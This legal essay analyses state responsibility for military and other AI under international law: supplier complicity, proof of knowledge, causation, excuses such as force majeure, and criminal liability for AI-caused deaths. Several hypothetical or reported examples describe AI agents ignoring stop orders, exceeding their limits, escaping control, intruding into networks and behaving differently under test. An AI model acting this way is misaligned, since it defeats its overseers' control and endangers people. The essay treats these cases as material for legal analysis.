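Many AI products need constant monitoring, updates and refinement while an army is using them, as SIPRI's *The military AI industry's involvement in armed conflict* (2026) explains. A company that makes shells, by contrast, can end its involvement at delivery. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, adds that armies without enough technical knowledge may depend on a supplier's advice during operations. It cites reports that forces have used AI developed and supported by companies in attacks in Gaza, Iran, Ukraine and Venezuela.

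The company's home state therefore keeps some influence long after the sale, and may not need a formal order to use it. Nishtha Gupta's *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (2026) reports that the American firm Planet Labs indefinitely withheld satellite images of Iran and the surrounding war zone at the White House's request. This makes it hard for the United States to argue that it has no influence over what its technology companies supply to a war.

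Roscini argues that common Article 1 requires states to regulate companies under their jurisdiction well before any fighting. Under Roscini's proposals, developers of military AI should have to assess whether their systems can comply with the law of armed conflict, deal with bad training data and cyber weaknesses, and tell users when a system is unreliable. Governments can also write similar conditions into their purchase contracts. These are proposals for meeting a general duty, so a state that chose other effective measures would not necessarily be in breach. A state cannot pass its duty on to its suppliers. Bruun and Goussac (2026), in *Collaboration without over-reliance*, warn against leaving it to industry to make military AI lawful by design.

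Companies that support an army also put people at home at risk. SIPRI notes that Iran struck Amazon Web Services data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, although the centres provided many civilian services. A data centre can become a military objective if an army relies on it. Additional Protocol I requires the parties to a conflict to keep civilians and civilian objects away from military objectives as far as feasible. A government at war should therefore try not to run its targeting software on the same servers that hold its hospitals' records.

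### A licence granted after credible reports

Suppose UN investigators report in January that an army has bombed apartment blocks at night without checking who was inside, killing 3,000 civilians. In March an ally (the supplier) licenses the army a model that ranks buildings for attack. The army promises in writing to obey the law. It runs the model on its own computers, but the supplier's contractor sends it monthly updates and error reports that show which buildings the model has ranked. By September the bombing has killed another 4,000 civilians.

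The claimant's strongest argument is against the decision in March to grant the licence. The January report had made further violations foreseeable, and the model was for the same activity that the investigators had criticised. A written promise from the same commanders was not a serious safeguard. The supplier probably breached common Article 1 by granting the licence, unless it had insisted on a stronger safeguard, such as a block on residential buildings that its own engineers could verify. It would reply that the article does not govern wars in which it is not fighting. The ICJ's 2024 order is good authority against that reply, though the court issued it at an early stage and with little explanation.

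The Arms Trade Treaty would not apply, because the model came without a weapon. If the supplier belonged to the EU, the army's record would be strong evidence of a clear risk under the common export rules, and campaigners could ask a national court to review the licence.

Article 16 would be difficult to apply to the first strikes, because in March the supplier knows of earlier violations but not that the army will commit new ones with this model. In May, error reports show that the model is ranking occupied apartment blocks highest, and newspapers publish photographs of the same blocks in ruins. When the contractor sends the June update anyway, the supplier knows that the army is using its help to strike occupied homes, and the update improves the tool that selects them. From June, a claim of aid or assistance looks strong, provided that the logs link the model to enough of the strikes and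 the court does not require proof that the supplier meant to facilitate the violations. Complicity in genocide would be much harder to establish, because it would require evidence that the army aimed to destroy a protected group and that the supplier knew this.

If the supplier had stopped the updates in May, demanded an explanation and withdrawn the licence, it would have had a reasonable defence for everything after that date, even though the army could have kept using the old version. If it had instead delivered the model in March as a finished file, with no updates or error reports, it would have known less and had almost no means of stopping the army. In that case, it should have been more careful about granting the licence.

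## Proving knowledge, causation and breach, and the state's excuses

Once an adviser has identified the duty that applies to a state's conduct, most of the remaining work is proof. The claimant must show what the state knew, when it breached the duty and what harm resulted, but the state often holds the records needed to show this. Even if the claimant proves all of this, the state may plead an excuse, which it must prove.

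### What the state knew

Actual knowledge means officials were aware of a danger. Constructive knowledge means the law treats them as aware because they should have been. Aid or assistance under Article 16 requires actual knowledge, while constructive knowledge is enough for most duties to prevent.

A claimant can prove actual knowledge with indirect evidence. In *Corfu Channel*, Albania had kept a close watch on the strait where the mines lay, and naval experts whom the court sent there reported that lookouts on the coast would have noticed anyone laying mines. The court concluded that Albania must have known about the minelaying.

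In an AI case, the ministry's own tests are the most direct evidence of what it knew. If a test in May showed that an agent kept working after its operators told it to stop, the ministry knew from May. The result presumably counts even if the engineers told no one else, because they belong to a state organ. A contractor's engineers do not, so the claimant would argue that the ministry should have asked for their results. Tests that found no problem help the state, though less than they once did. The second *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026, warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so testers can miss a dangerous capability.

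Accidents with similar systems elsewhere, such as the intrusions by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, also put a state on notice, at least once the press has covered them. The government's own incident files are even better evidence of knowledge, since they may show who read about a near miss and what they did next.

The *International AI Safety Report* is useful to claimants because governments helped to produce it. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chaired the first edition, published in January 2025, and 30 countries, including the United States and China, nominated experts to its advisory panel. Those governments can hardly deny having heard of the risks it describes. But a respondent would also quote the first edition, because it recorded deep disagreement about the risk that AI escapes human control. Some experts thought this implausible, others thought it likely, and others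 considered it a modest risk that deserved attention because of its severity.

Officials' statements carry particular weight when they go against their own state's interest. The ICJ treated such statements as a kind of admission in its 1986 judgment on the contras. In April 2025 Xi Jinping called for early-warning and emergency-response systems for AI risks. In July the White House acknowledged in *America's AI Action Plan* that the most powerful AI systems might soon create new national security risks, including from cyberattacks and biological weapons. A claimant could also cite the elements on autonomous weapons that the United States and Russia accepted in September 2026.

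Reassuring statements by a state's leaders protect it much less. US Vice-President JD Vance, for example, told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. A state cannot use such statements to disprove constructive knowledge, which depends on what it should have known about the risk.

### A general warning or a specific one

Most of this evidence shows only that a government knew advanced AI could be dangerous, not that it knew anything about the system that later killed people. Whether general knowledge is enough depends on which precaution the claimant says the state failed to take.

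The International Law Commission explains in its commentary on the 2001 articles on transboundary harm that a state must take continuing measures to find out which activities carry a risk. A general warning should therefore be enough to oblige a state to investigate. Suppose a health ministry runs a protein-design model and reads that such models might help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. The state would probably breach its duty of care if the ministry never tested its own model, but it would not have to switch the model off until it had specific evidence, such as a test in which the model proposed changes that would let a virus evade a vaccine.

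For some rules, a general warning is almost no use as proof of knowledge. General reports about AI do not show a serious risk of genocide in a particular province, and they are far from enough to prove the knowledge that makes a supplier responsible under Article 16.

Nuno Marques, who researches law and cybersecurity at Leeds Beckett University, argues that if a state deploys an AI cyber tool without adequate testing, safeguards or supervision, courts should treat harm from the tool's predictable behaviour as foreseeable. He gives the example of Stuxnet, malware that reportedly targeted particular industrial control systems but spread well beyond them. The better view is that the state only has to foresee the kind of harm, even though a respondent would argue that nobody can predict a learning system's behaviour. For example, officials who know that an agent can spread between networks do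 not need to know which hospital it will reach.

Judges would also have to guard against hindsight. A large government receives hundreds of warnings a year about pandemics, solar storms and bank failures, and after a disaster the one that came true looks obvious. It seems fairer to ask what careful governments with similar resources did about the same warning at the time. If most of them had tested their AI models, a respondent state that had not would have little defence.

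### When the breach happens

Under Article 14(3) of the Articles on State Responsibility, the breach of a duty to prevent an event begins when the event occurs and lasts for as long as the event continues and remains contrary to the duty. If an agent disables a neighbour's hospital network from 3 to 20 October, the breach lasts for that period. Months of carelessness beforehand would be evidence of the breach but not part of it.

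The ICJ similarly distinguished preparation from breach in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997), a dispute over dams on the Danube. Czechoslovakia began work in November 1991 on a plan to divert the river on its own territory, and diverted it in October 1992. The court held that only the diversion was unlawful. By analogy, a state that trains a dangerous AI agent has not yet breached a duty to prevent the deaths the agent may cause.

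On this reading, the claimant must wait for the disaster unless it can rely on a duty to take care rather than a duty to ensure that an event does not happen. In 2015 the ICJ found that Costa Rica had broken international law by building a road along its border river with Nicaragua without first assessing the environmental impact, even though Nicaragua could not prove significant harm to the river. Judge Donoghue added in a separate opinion that a state can be responsible for a lack of due diligence at the planning stage even if nobody has suffered material damage. Brunnée reads the climate opinion as extending this position to the no-harm rule as a whole.

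Both approaches can apply to one accident. Suppose a government skips its risk assessment in March and releases an agent in June, and the agent causes a disaster in October. The government breaches a duty to assess the risk before release by June at the latest, but it breaches a duty to prevent the disaster only in October. An adviser who wants to stop the release would plead the first duty. After October, the adviser would plead both, since the earlier breach helps show that the state did not take reasonable care to prevent the disaster.

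It is unclear how far judges will split duties in this way. Almost any duty to prevent an event can be redescribed as a duty to take precautions against it, and Article 14(3) would then have nothing to cover. The wording of each treaty should determine when a breach occurs. "Take all necessary measures" suggests that a state is in breach once it fails to take them, even before any damage, while under "ensure that no damage occurs" the breach would come only with the damage.

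### What the breach caused

Causation matters most to a claimant that wants compensation, because Article 31 (reproduced on Trans-Lex) requires a responsible state to make full reparation for the injury its wrongful act caused.

In the Srebrenica case, the ICJ asked whether there was a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between Serbia's failure to prevent the genocide and the deaths. It would have found one only if the evidence showed with enough certainty that the genocide would have been averted if Serbia had done its duty. Serbia had influence over the Bosnian Serb leaders, but the evidence did not show that they would have given way. Serbia therefore owed no compensation, but it had still breached its duty, because the argument that its efforts would have failed was no defence to the breach.

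The court was more flexible in February 2022, when it decided what Uganda owed the Democratic Republic of the Congo for its part in the war of 1998 to 2003. Uganda had occupied the district of Ituri and failed to protect people there from other armed groups. For Ituri, the judges reversed the burden of proof, so Uganda had to show that its failure did not cause a particular injury. They also held that a state can be responsible for damage even if other actors contributed to it. Depending on the circumstances, one of several wrongdoers must repair all the damage, or the court should divide responsibility among them.

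Congo had claimed more than 11 billion dollars but could not document most individual losses. The court estimated that Uganda owed reparation for between 10,000 and 15,000 deaths, and awarded a global sum of 225 million dollars for harm to people and another 100 million for property and natural resources. A state whose AI killed thousands might still have to pay even if nobody had a complete list of the dead. But Uganda occupied and controlled the district, and a state that only licensed or hosted a system would argue that its position was closer to Serbia's.

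In its 2025 climate opinion, the ICJ kept the test of a sufficiently direct and certain causal link and described it as flexible. A claimant would first have to connect a heatwave or flood to human-made climate change, and then connect the damage to a particular state or group of states. The court accepted that the second link is harder to prove than for a local source of pollution, but not impossible, and left it to be decided case by case. If several governments' trading agents or cyber defences interacted and a collapse followed, investigators would likewise first establish that the interaction caused it, and then what each agent contributed. The second step might be easier than for greenhouse gases, because software can leave a time-stamped record of each action.

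A hacker or an enemy may also intervene between the state's carelessness and the harm. Marques argues that exploiting a well-known weakness, such as corrupted training data, should not normally break the chain of causation, because the state could have anticipated it. Only very sophisticated or unprecedented manipulation might do so. The *Naulilaa* arbitration of 1928 supports the general idea. German troops had attacked Portuguese posts in Angola, and the Portuguese withdrawal set off an uprising. The arbitrators held that Germany was also liable for indirect damage that it should have foreseen.

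### Better testing and a disaster that might have happened anyway

Suppose a government releases an AI system that runs a national power grid. The chance of a disastrous failure is 10 per cent, but it would have been 4 per cent if the government had done the testing that due diligence required. The system fails, and the blackout in a neighbouring state kills 20,000 people and costs 10 billion dollars.

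If 100 such releases would lead to ten disasters with poor testing and four with proper testing, proper testing would avoid six of the ten. So when a disaster follows poor testing, there is a 60 per cent chance that proper testing would have avoided it. This assumes that proper testing never causes a disaster that would not otherwise have occurred.

The result depends heavily on the legal test. If the claimant must show that the breach more likely than not caused the loss, a 60 per cent probability is enough and the state pays for the whole loss. Under the Srebrenica test, 60 per cent would probably not be certain enough, so the state would pay nothing. A court could also award a share of the loss equal to the probability, although the ICJ has never openly done this. The table shows the award under each approach for a loss of 10 billion dollars.

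| Chance of disaster with proper testing | Share of disasters avoided | More likely than not | Srebrenica test | Proportional share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 20% | Nothing | Nothing | $2 billion |
| 6% | 40% | Nothing | Nothing | $4 billion |
| 4% | 60% | $10 billion | Probably nothing | $6 billion |
| 1% | 90% | $10 billion | Perhaps $10 billion | $9 billion |

A proportional award fits this problem best, because under the other two approaches a government whose testing was always somewhat too weak might never pay for any of the extra disasters it caused. The Uganda judgment gives a claimant some support, since the judges accepted a rough overall figure, but they were estimating the size of a loss, not the probability that Uganda had caused it.

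The 60 per cent figure is also only a starting point. The chance that proper testing would have prevented this disaster rises towards 100 per cent if investigators find that the grid system failed because of a fault that every standard test looks for, and falls towards zero if the cause was a flaw that no known test could detect. A claimant should therefore spend money on finding out how the system failed before it argues about percentages.

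### How certain the judges must be

The claimant bears the burden of proof. Just Security explained before the Myanmar judgment that even if the respondent produces no evidence, the court must still decide whether the claimant's evidence meets the standard of proof.

In the Myanmar case, according to Aceris Law, the court required "fully conclusive" evidence that a state had committed genocide or the related acts in Article III of the Genocide Convention, such as conspiracy and complicity. For failures to prevent and to punish, it required a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation. Milanovic, on EJIL: Talk!, considers "fully conclusive" indistinguishable in practice from the criminal standard, beyond reasonable doubt, and thinks it would also apply to findings of war crimes and crimes against humanity. Judge Charlesworth, who had asked the court to rethink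 its approach, took a different view.

Proof at a high level of certainty is easier to provide than it sounds when the duty concerns a risk. The claimant has to prove firmly that there was a serious risk and that the state should have known of it, but not that disaster was certain to follow. A test report that put the chance of failure at one in ten could be excellent proof of a risk.

Claims about accidents may require less proof. The *Trail Smelter* arbitrators required clear and convincing evidence, but in *Pulp Mills* Judge Greenwood wrote separately that an environmental claimant should only have to show that its facts are more likely than not to be true. He thought a higher standard would make such claims almost impossible to win because so much of the science is uncertain. The science behind most AI accidents is uncertain too. The International Court of Justice has not said which standard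 applies to the no-harm rule.

According to Akin, the ICJ treats material prepared for the litigation with caution and prefers records made at the time by people with direct knowledge. An engineer's message sent on the night of an AI system's failure would count for more than an expert's reconstruction two years later.

*From Fact Finding to Fact Proving at the ICJ* (Opinio Juris, 2026) recounts that Myanmar objected to relying on investigators who were not judges. The court still found the UN fact-finding mission's factual reports generally reliable, although the mission used a lower standard of proof. The court gave no weight to outsiders' legal conclusions. A report by a government's AI safety institute might therefore help prove that a model was unsafe, but not that releasing it was unlawful.

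### Missing logs and models nobody can explain

Myanmar controlled much of the evidence and did not co-operate, so the judges allowed themselves "more liberal recourse to inferences of fact". They did not reverse the burden of proof by requiring Myanmar to disprove genocide. This use of inference goes back to *Corfu Channel*, where Albania's exclusive control of its territory made direct proof difficult for the British.

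In an AI dispute, this approach would most obviously apply to missing logs. Suppose autonomous drones kill 3,000 people in one night, and the army can produce its flight logs for every night except that one. A court could readily infer that the missing logs would have shown the drones over the town, and perhaps that operators received warnings and ignored them. It could less easily infer that anyone intended to destroy an ethnic group, because such intent would still have to be the only reasonable inference from all the evidence.

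If the army deleted the logs after the court ordered it to keep them, the deletion is a separate breach. The court found such a breach by Myanmar. If the army never kept logs, it had nothing to preserve and the inference is weaker, but a state that ran lethal drones without recording what they did would have trouble showing that it supervised them.

A state might also say that its logs exist but are secret. The court can ask for documents and formally note a refusal, though it does not always hold the refusal against the state. It drew no conclusion against the United Kingdom for withholding naval orders in *Corfu Channel*. In the Srebrenica case it declined Bosnia's request to demand uncensored minutes of Serbia's defence council. A claimant would therefore be unwise to rely on what a secret log might contain.

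An unexplainable model is a different problem, because the state may hand over every record and still be unable to say why the model acted as it did. No one is hiding the explanation, so there is little reason to draw inferences against the state. The missing explanation often does not matter to a due diligence claim, because the claimant has to show what officials knew and which precautions they omitted, and can do so without knowing how the model reached its output.

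The court's Statute also allows it to appoint experts to test the model. They could run a preserved copy thousands of times on the inputs from the day of the disaster, much as the naval experts tested what lookouts could see from the Albanian coast. If the model fired on a crowd in 300 of 1,000 runs, the state would struggle to argue that the attack was a freak event. These tests require the exact version of the model, so a claimant should ask early for an order to preserve both the model and its logs.

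A malfunction can also serve as an innocent explanation in a genocide case. Klamberg (2026), in *The Only Reasonable Inference*, argues that judges need a method for testing alternative explanations, which should ask whether the evidence supports the alternative and whether it excludes genocidal intent. If an army says that faulty software picked out a minority's villages, the first step is to check whether the software was faulty. If experts find a fault, the judges must still ask whether it accounts for everything the officers did.

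### Force majeure

A government whose AI system escapes its control would probably invoke force majeure first. Under Article 23 of the Articles on State Responsibility, the state must have faced an irresistible force or an unforeseen event, beyond its control, that made it materially impossible to meet its obligation. The excuse fails if the situation is due to the state's own conduct, alone or combined with other factors, or if the state has assumed the risk of it.

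Material impossibility is a demanding condition. After French agents sank the *Rainbow Warrior*, a Greenpeace ship, in New Zealand in 1985, France agreed to keep two of them on a Pacific island for three years but brought both home early. Arbitrators held in 1990 that force majeure requires absolute impossibility, and that difficulty or expense is not enough. Under that standard, a government could not plead force majeure if it could have shut down a runaway AI agent by switching off its own stock exchange for a week, however painful that would have been.

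Most governments would fail earlier, because they chose to release the system. If officials launched an agent knowing that it sometimes ignored its limits, its escape is due to their own conduct. Their one decent reply is that, according to the International Law Commission, contributing to the situation does not by itself rule out the excuse, and a state that contributed unwittingly and in good faith may still rely on it. But a government can show this kind of good faith only if it looked for the danger. If it looked properly and found nothing, it has probably met its duty of due diligence already, and so has no breach to excuse.

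The exception for assumed risk is narrower than its wording suggests. According to the Commission, a state must accept the risk unequivocally and towards the states to which it owes the obligation. Taking a risk in secret therefore does not qualify. A public promise to answer for anything a system does would qualify, and a treaty clause might, but in most cases a claimant should rely on the state's own conduct instead.

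The excuse would still work in a few cases. An earthquake might destroy both the main and reserve control centres of a well-tested system minutes before it had to be stopped. An attack by another state using a technique nobody had seen before might do the same.

### Distress, necessity and self-defence

Distress applies when the person acting has no other reasonable way to save their own life or the lives of people in their care. For example, a pilot whose automated controls fail may land in a foreign country without permission. In the *Rainbow Warrior* case, the arbitrators accepted that urgent medical reasons could justify flying one agent out, but France still broke its obligation by not sending him back. Distress can hardly excuse catastrophic harm, because it does not cover an act likely to create a comparable or greater danger.

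A state can plead necessity only if breaking its obligation was the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril. The breach must not seriously harm an essential interest of another state or of the international community, and the state must not have contributed to the peril. In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*, Hungary argued that environmental dangers justified abandoning its part of the dam project. The ICJ found those dangers too uncertain, noted that Hungary had other ways to deal with them, and held that Hungary had helped cause the situation.

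A government might argue that it had to release an untested military AI because a rival was about to release a better one. This argument would almost certainly fail, because a rival's progress is rarely an imminent peril, the government could have tested faster or negotiated, and it had itself joined the race.

Necessity may be more useful to a state trying to stop a disaster. In 1967 the British government bombed the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker that had run aground outside British waters, to burn off its oil. The Commission cites this as a plausible case of necessity. A state that broke into foreign servers to disable an AI agent attacking its hospitals could make a similar argument, provided the host government would not act in time and the intrusion did not shut down the host's hospitals.

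Self-defence requires an armed attack and a response that is necessary and proportionate. It does not excuse breaches of the law of armed conflict, so an attacked state must still distinguish soldiers from civilians when it uses autonomous weapons. In *Oil Platforms* (2003), the ICJ rejected the American claim of self-defence partly because the United States had not proved that Iran fired the missile that hit a tanker off Kuwait. If a state launches a strike because an AI early-warning system reported missiles that do not exist, it will be unable to prove an attack. Some lawyers would excuse an honest and reasonable mistake, but the court's approach in *Oil Platforms* gives that view little support.

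No excuse covers a breach of a peremptory norm such as the ban on genocide. Even a successful excuse may leave the state owing compensation for material loss, because Article 27 expressly keeps that question open.

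## Investigating and punishing the people responsible

A state with a valid excuse for the original harm may still have to investigate it and punish anyone who committed a crime. Investigators of a massacre can usually assume that somebody is guilty, but after an AI disaster that kills thousands, they may find that nobody committed a crime.

### What the duty to punish requires

Article V of the Genocide Convention requires each party to pass laws that give effect to the treaty and set effective penalties. Under Article VI, the state where the genocide took place must try the suspects, unless an international criminal court with jurisdiction does so. Under Article VII, the parties promise to extradite suspects in line with their own laws and treaties. In 2007 the ICJ read Article VI literally and held that Serbia did not have to try the Srebrenica killers itself, because the massacre took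 place in Bosnia. Serbia did, however, have to arrest suspects on its territory and hand them to the Yugoslavia tribunal. A state whose officers use an AI program from its own territory to select victims in a neighbouring country might therefore argue that the Convention does not require it to try those officers.

The Genocide Convention does not mention investigation, but in the Myanmar judgment the ICJ treated it as a separate duty that comes before prosecution. Akin explains that the duty arises once there are reasonable grounds to suspect genocide or a related act, such as attempt or complicity. The inquiry must be prompt, thorough, effective, independent and impartial. Aceris Law notes that the reasonable-grounds threshold is lower than the standard a claimant must meet to prove genocide in court. A government therefore cannot wait for proof of the killers' intent before it opens an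 inquiry.

Myanmar's efforts to punish those responsible amounted to little. In its best-known prosecution, seven soldiers received ten-year sentences for killing ten Rohingya men at the village of Inn Din, but the authorities freed them after less than a year. Myanmar had also failed to pass the legislation that Article V requires. According to Human Rights Watch, the court treated these failures as continuing violations, so nine years after the killings Myanmar must still legislate, investigate and prosecute. But Min Aung Hlaing, who commanded the army at the time, now leads the government. Wittner's *Crime and Punishment on the International Level* reports that he has announced that Myanmar will not comply with "inappropriate" parts of the ruling, without saying which parts. The duty to punish is weakest when the suspects run the state, and better evidence from software would not change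 that.

When an AI system has killed someone, the inquiry has to be prompt, partly because a routine update can replace the version that was used. The inquiry would hardly be independent if it were led by the office that bought the system, or if it relied on the manufacturer to explain its own product. To be thorough, investigators would have to examine the conduct of the operator and of the people who set the thresholds, read the test reports and signed the approval.

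### Grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions

Every state has joined the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which list certain war crimes as grave breaches, including the wilful killing of prisoners of war and of civilians in enemy hands. Each state must pass criminal laws against grave breaches, search for suspects of any nationality, and either try them or hand them over to another state that has a good case against them. Unlike the duty to prosecute under Article VI of the Genocide Convention, this duty applies wherever the crime took place. An officer suspected of a grave breach could be arrested while visiting a country that had no part in the war.

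Most victims of an AI targeting system would be outside the attacker's control, so Additional Protocol I is more relevant to them. It adds to the list wilful attacks on civilians and indiscriminate attacks launched in the knowledge that they will cause excessive civilian harm. In both cases the attack must cause death or serious injury. The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol interprets "wilfully" to include recklessness, which means knowingly taking a serious risk, but not ordinary negligence, which means failing to notice a risk that a careful person would have seen. The Yugoslavia tribunal adopted this interpretation in 2003, when it convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, over the shelling and sniping of civilians in Sarajevo.

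On that reading, a party to the Protocol may have to prosecute a commander who released a drone swarm knowing that it often mistook civilians for soldiers. The United States and other states outside the Protocol do not have this treaty duty. The grave breaches rules apply only to wars between states and to occupations. In a civil war, a claimant would rely on a state's customary duty to investigate possible war crimes by its own forces or on its territory.

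### Intent under the Rome Statute

The International Criminal Court (ICC) requires more than recklessness for most crimes. Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge unless another provision sets a different standard. A person intends a consequence by meaning to cause it or by being aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". In 2014, in the case of Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, the court's appeals judges described this second standard as virtual certainty. An accused who knew only that civilians might die would normally be acquitted.

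This test is awkward to apply when an AI system has a known error rate. Suppose an autonomous drone is known to have a 5 per cent chance of attacking civilians on each mission. A commander who orders one mission takes a risk, but if the errors are independent, one who orders 200 can be more than 99.99 per cent sure that the drone will attack civilians at least once. A prosecutor could argue that this is virtual certainty.

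The defence would answer that every long artillery campaign is also certain to include some stray shells, and that this does not make all gunners murderers. The defence has the better argument on the war crime of intentionally directing attacks against civilians, because the commander did not choose civilians as the target of any mission. The prosecutor's argument is more promising for the separate crime of launching an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. Even there, the judges would probably examine each attack separately, and no international court has convicted anyone based on the sum of many small risks.

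### Whom prosecutors could charge

Suppose an army sends a swarm of autonomous drones to destroy artillery hidden around a town. The drones mistake market stalls for gun positions and kill 2,000 civilians.

*The operator.* Article 25 covers people who commit a crime themselves, whether with a rifle or a drone. If the operator had knowingly sent the swarm to the market, the AI would create no special difficulty. But this operator believed the targets were guns. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact, even a careless one, excludes criminal responsibility if it negates the required intent or knowledge. The case would change if the operator saw the market on a screen and let the attack continue.

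*The commander.* A commander who orders an attack faces the same test of intent as the operator. Article 28 adds command responsibility, which has a lower standard. Military commanders are criminally responsible if they should have known that forces under their effective control were committing crimes, or were about to, and did not take all necessary and reasonable measures within their power to prevent or punish those crimes. This standard is close to negligence, so it seems well suited to an officer who never read the test reports.

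But Article 28 requires an underlying crime. The drones cannot commit one because the ICC has jurisdiction only over natural persons, and the operator did not commit one because the strike was an honest mistake, so the commander had no crime to prevent. The case against the commander would be much stronger if operators had been using the drones to hunt civilians and the commander had ignored complaints about it. Even then, a conviction would be uncertain. In 2018 the appeals judges acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician whose militia had killed and raped in the Central African Republic, partly because the trial judges had not properly considered the limits on what a distant commander could do.

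*The official who approved the system*, such as a minister or procurement chief, is normally a civilian superior, and Article 28 is more lenient to civilians. The prosecutor must prove that subordinates committed crimes and that the official knew of them or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. Article 30 requires awareness that the deaths will happen, and an official who hid a failed safety test to meet a deadline may sincerely have expected the system to work. This is probably the most troubling of the four acquittals, because the official may have known more about the danger than anyone in the field.

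Aiding a crime under Article 25 of the Rome Statute requires the purpose of facilitating it, which few AI developers have. But the article also covers people who contribute to a crime by a group with a common purpose, and they need only know that the group intends to commit the crime. In 2014 the ICC convicted Germain Katanga on this basis for helping to arm a militia that massacred villagers at Bogoro in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. A company director who kept updating a targeting model after learning that its users meant to kill civilians would be in a similar position.

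There is an older precedent for charging suppliers. In 1946 a British military court in Hamburg convicted Bruno Tesch and his deputy, Karl Weinbacher, of supplying Zyklon B to concentration camps while knowing that the SS used it to kill people. It acquitted their technician, Joachim Drosihn, because the evidence did not show that he could have influenced the supply. The same reasoning would protect most programmers at a large AI company, who have no say in whom it supplies. The ICC cannot try the company itself, because the court can try only natural persons.

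In the market case, then, none of the four has clearly committed a crime under the Rome Statute. The ICC prosecutor's policy on cyber-enabled crimes, published in December 2025, does not change this. The prosecutor's office considers that people can commit or facilitate the existing crimes by cyber means, so it could charge someone who deliberately used malware in a war to cut off a hospital's electricity and kill the patients. The same reasoning applies if the attacker gives the task to an AI agent. But the policy only guides the prosecutor's staff and cannot lower the standard in Article 30. If an agent shut the hospital down while pursuing a harmless goal, the prosecutor would still have to prove that someone intended the deaths or was virtually certain they would happen.

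### The responsibility gap

Philosophers noticed this problem before autonomous weapons were in use. In 2004, Andreas Matthias wrote that learning machines create a "responsibility gap" because their makers and operators can no longer predict what the machines will do. In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow applied the idea to war, arguing that it would be unfair to blame the programmer or the commander for a choice the machine made on its own, and that punishing a machine makes no sense. He concluded that using such weapons would be wrong, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for each death.

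The usual reply, made by Michael Schmitt and other military lawyers, is that somebody always decided to deploy the weapon and remains responsible for that decision. Castellanos-Jankiewicz thinks existing law fails once a weapon has lost contact. His main evidence is the Zaporizhzhia attack of July 2026, in which a Russian drone killed three Ukrainians. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station. The drone, which steered itself with a commercial Nvidia chip, failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians. He argues that it is unclear who intended the deaths, because the operators had selected a category of target rather than a victim.

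That argument is weaker than it appears, because a gunner who shells a residential district does not select a victim either, and courts have convicted people for such shelling. An investigator would also ask why the operators chose a petrol station. If it had no military use, the attack may already have been a war crime before the drone missed. Castellanos-Jankiewicz is more convincing when he writes that prosecutors are unlikely to charge a commander whose system kills unforeseeably where nobody can observe it.

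Schmitt's side is right that a human decision can always be found, but a decision to deploy a weapon is a crime only if the person who made it had the required state of mind. If a commander used the weapon to murder civilians, the law covers the case. If everyone tested the weapon properly and the failure was unforeseeable, nobody is guilty, and a conviction would be unjust. The serious gap concerns people who knew of a substantial danger and went ahead, because they deserve blame but the Rome Statute mostly does not cover them.

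### Proposals to close the gap

Making recklessness sufficient for conviction would address that gap most directly. Jens David Ohlin, an American scholar of criminal law, has argued for doing more to punish commanders who recklessly deploy autonomous weapons. Prosecutors in the market case could then charge the official who hid the failed test. Convicting the official of a separate offence with lower sentences would be fairer than convicting them of murder. Military lawyers would object that all commanders take risks with civilian lives, and that judges might mistake bad luck for recklessness. Limiting the offence to ignoring a documented failure or skipping a required test would answer much of this objection.

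The ICC's judges could not make the change themselves, because Article 22 of the Rome Statute forbids them to extend a crime by analogy. An amendment to Article 30 would take effect only after seven-eighths of the member states accepted it. National parliaments can act sooner, and many countries already punish reckless killing as manslaughter. But a soldier fighting lawfully in a war between states is immune from foreign prosecution for acts that are not war crimes, so an ordinary manslaughter charge would usually have to come from the soldier's own state.

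A wider form of command responsibility would treat an AI system like a subordinate, making commanders answer for what they should have known about it. This would give officers a strong reason to read the test reports. It would also punish them severely for negligence, and they might be blamed for defects that the ministry never told them about. A separate penalty for failing to supervise the system would be easier to defend than a conviction for the deaths themselves.

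In *War Torts: Accountability for Autonomous Weapons* (2016), the American law professor Rebecca Crootof proposed giving up the search for a guilty individual and making states liable for serious violations of the law of armed conflict by autonomous weapons, even if nobody acted intentionally or recklessly. In a longer article in 2022, she extended the idea to civilian harm from lawful attacks. The survivors of the market attack would not need to prove what any officer was thinking, and the state would have a financial reason to buy safer weapons. But a rich state might treat the payments as a cost of war, and the official who hid the test would face no penalty. War torts would also need a treaty, which would meet the same resistance as other plans for liability without fault.

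Castellanos-Jankiewicz also wants a treaty that would impose enforceable obligations on states that field unpredictable weapons and make the companies that build them liable. Company liability would add more to existing law, because the September 2026 text on autonomous weapons gives companies no responsibility. He does not say whether a company would be liable without fault, a question that would decide most cases. The treaty would also need an exception to company liability for cases where armies altered the product or ignored its instructions. Like war torts, company liability would compensate victims without punishing anyone.

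Of these proposals, a narrow offence of reckless deployment would best help states meet their duty to punish, while war torts would help victims most. A state could adopt both, since survivors can be compensated without a conviction.

### What the duty demands when nobody committed a crime

A state does not have to prosecute people who committed no crime, and it may not create an offence retroactively to convict them. The duty to investigate still applies, because it depends on what the state had reason to suspect at the start. As with the duty to prevent genocide after the Myanmar judgment, a state that refused to investigate credible signs of genocide could probably be in breach even if historians later showed that the killers lacked specific intent. The ICJ has not yet had to decide this.

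The bombing near Kunduz in Afghanistan shows that an inquiry can properly end without charges. In September 2009 Georg Klein, a German colonel, ordered an air strike on two fuel tankers that insurgents had seized. The strike killed dozens of people, many of them civilians. German prosecutors closed the case because Klein had believed, partly on an informant's word, that only insurgents were present. Abdul Hanan, who lost two sons, complained to the European Court of Human Rights. In 2021 the court held unanimously that Germany had investigated adequately.

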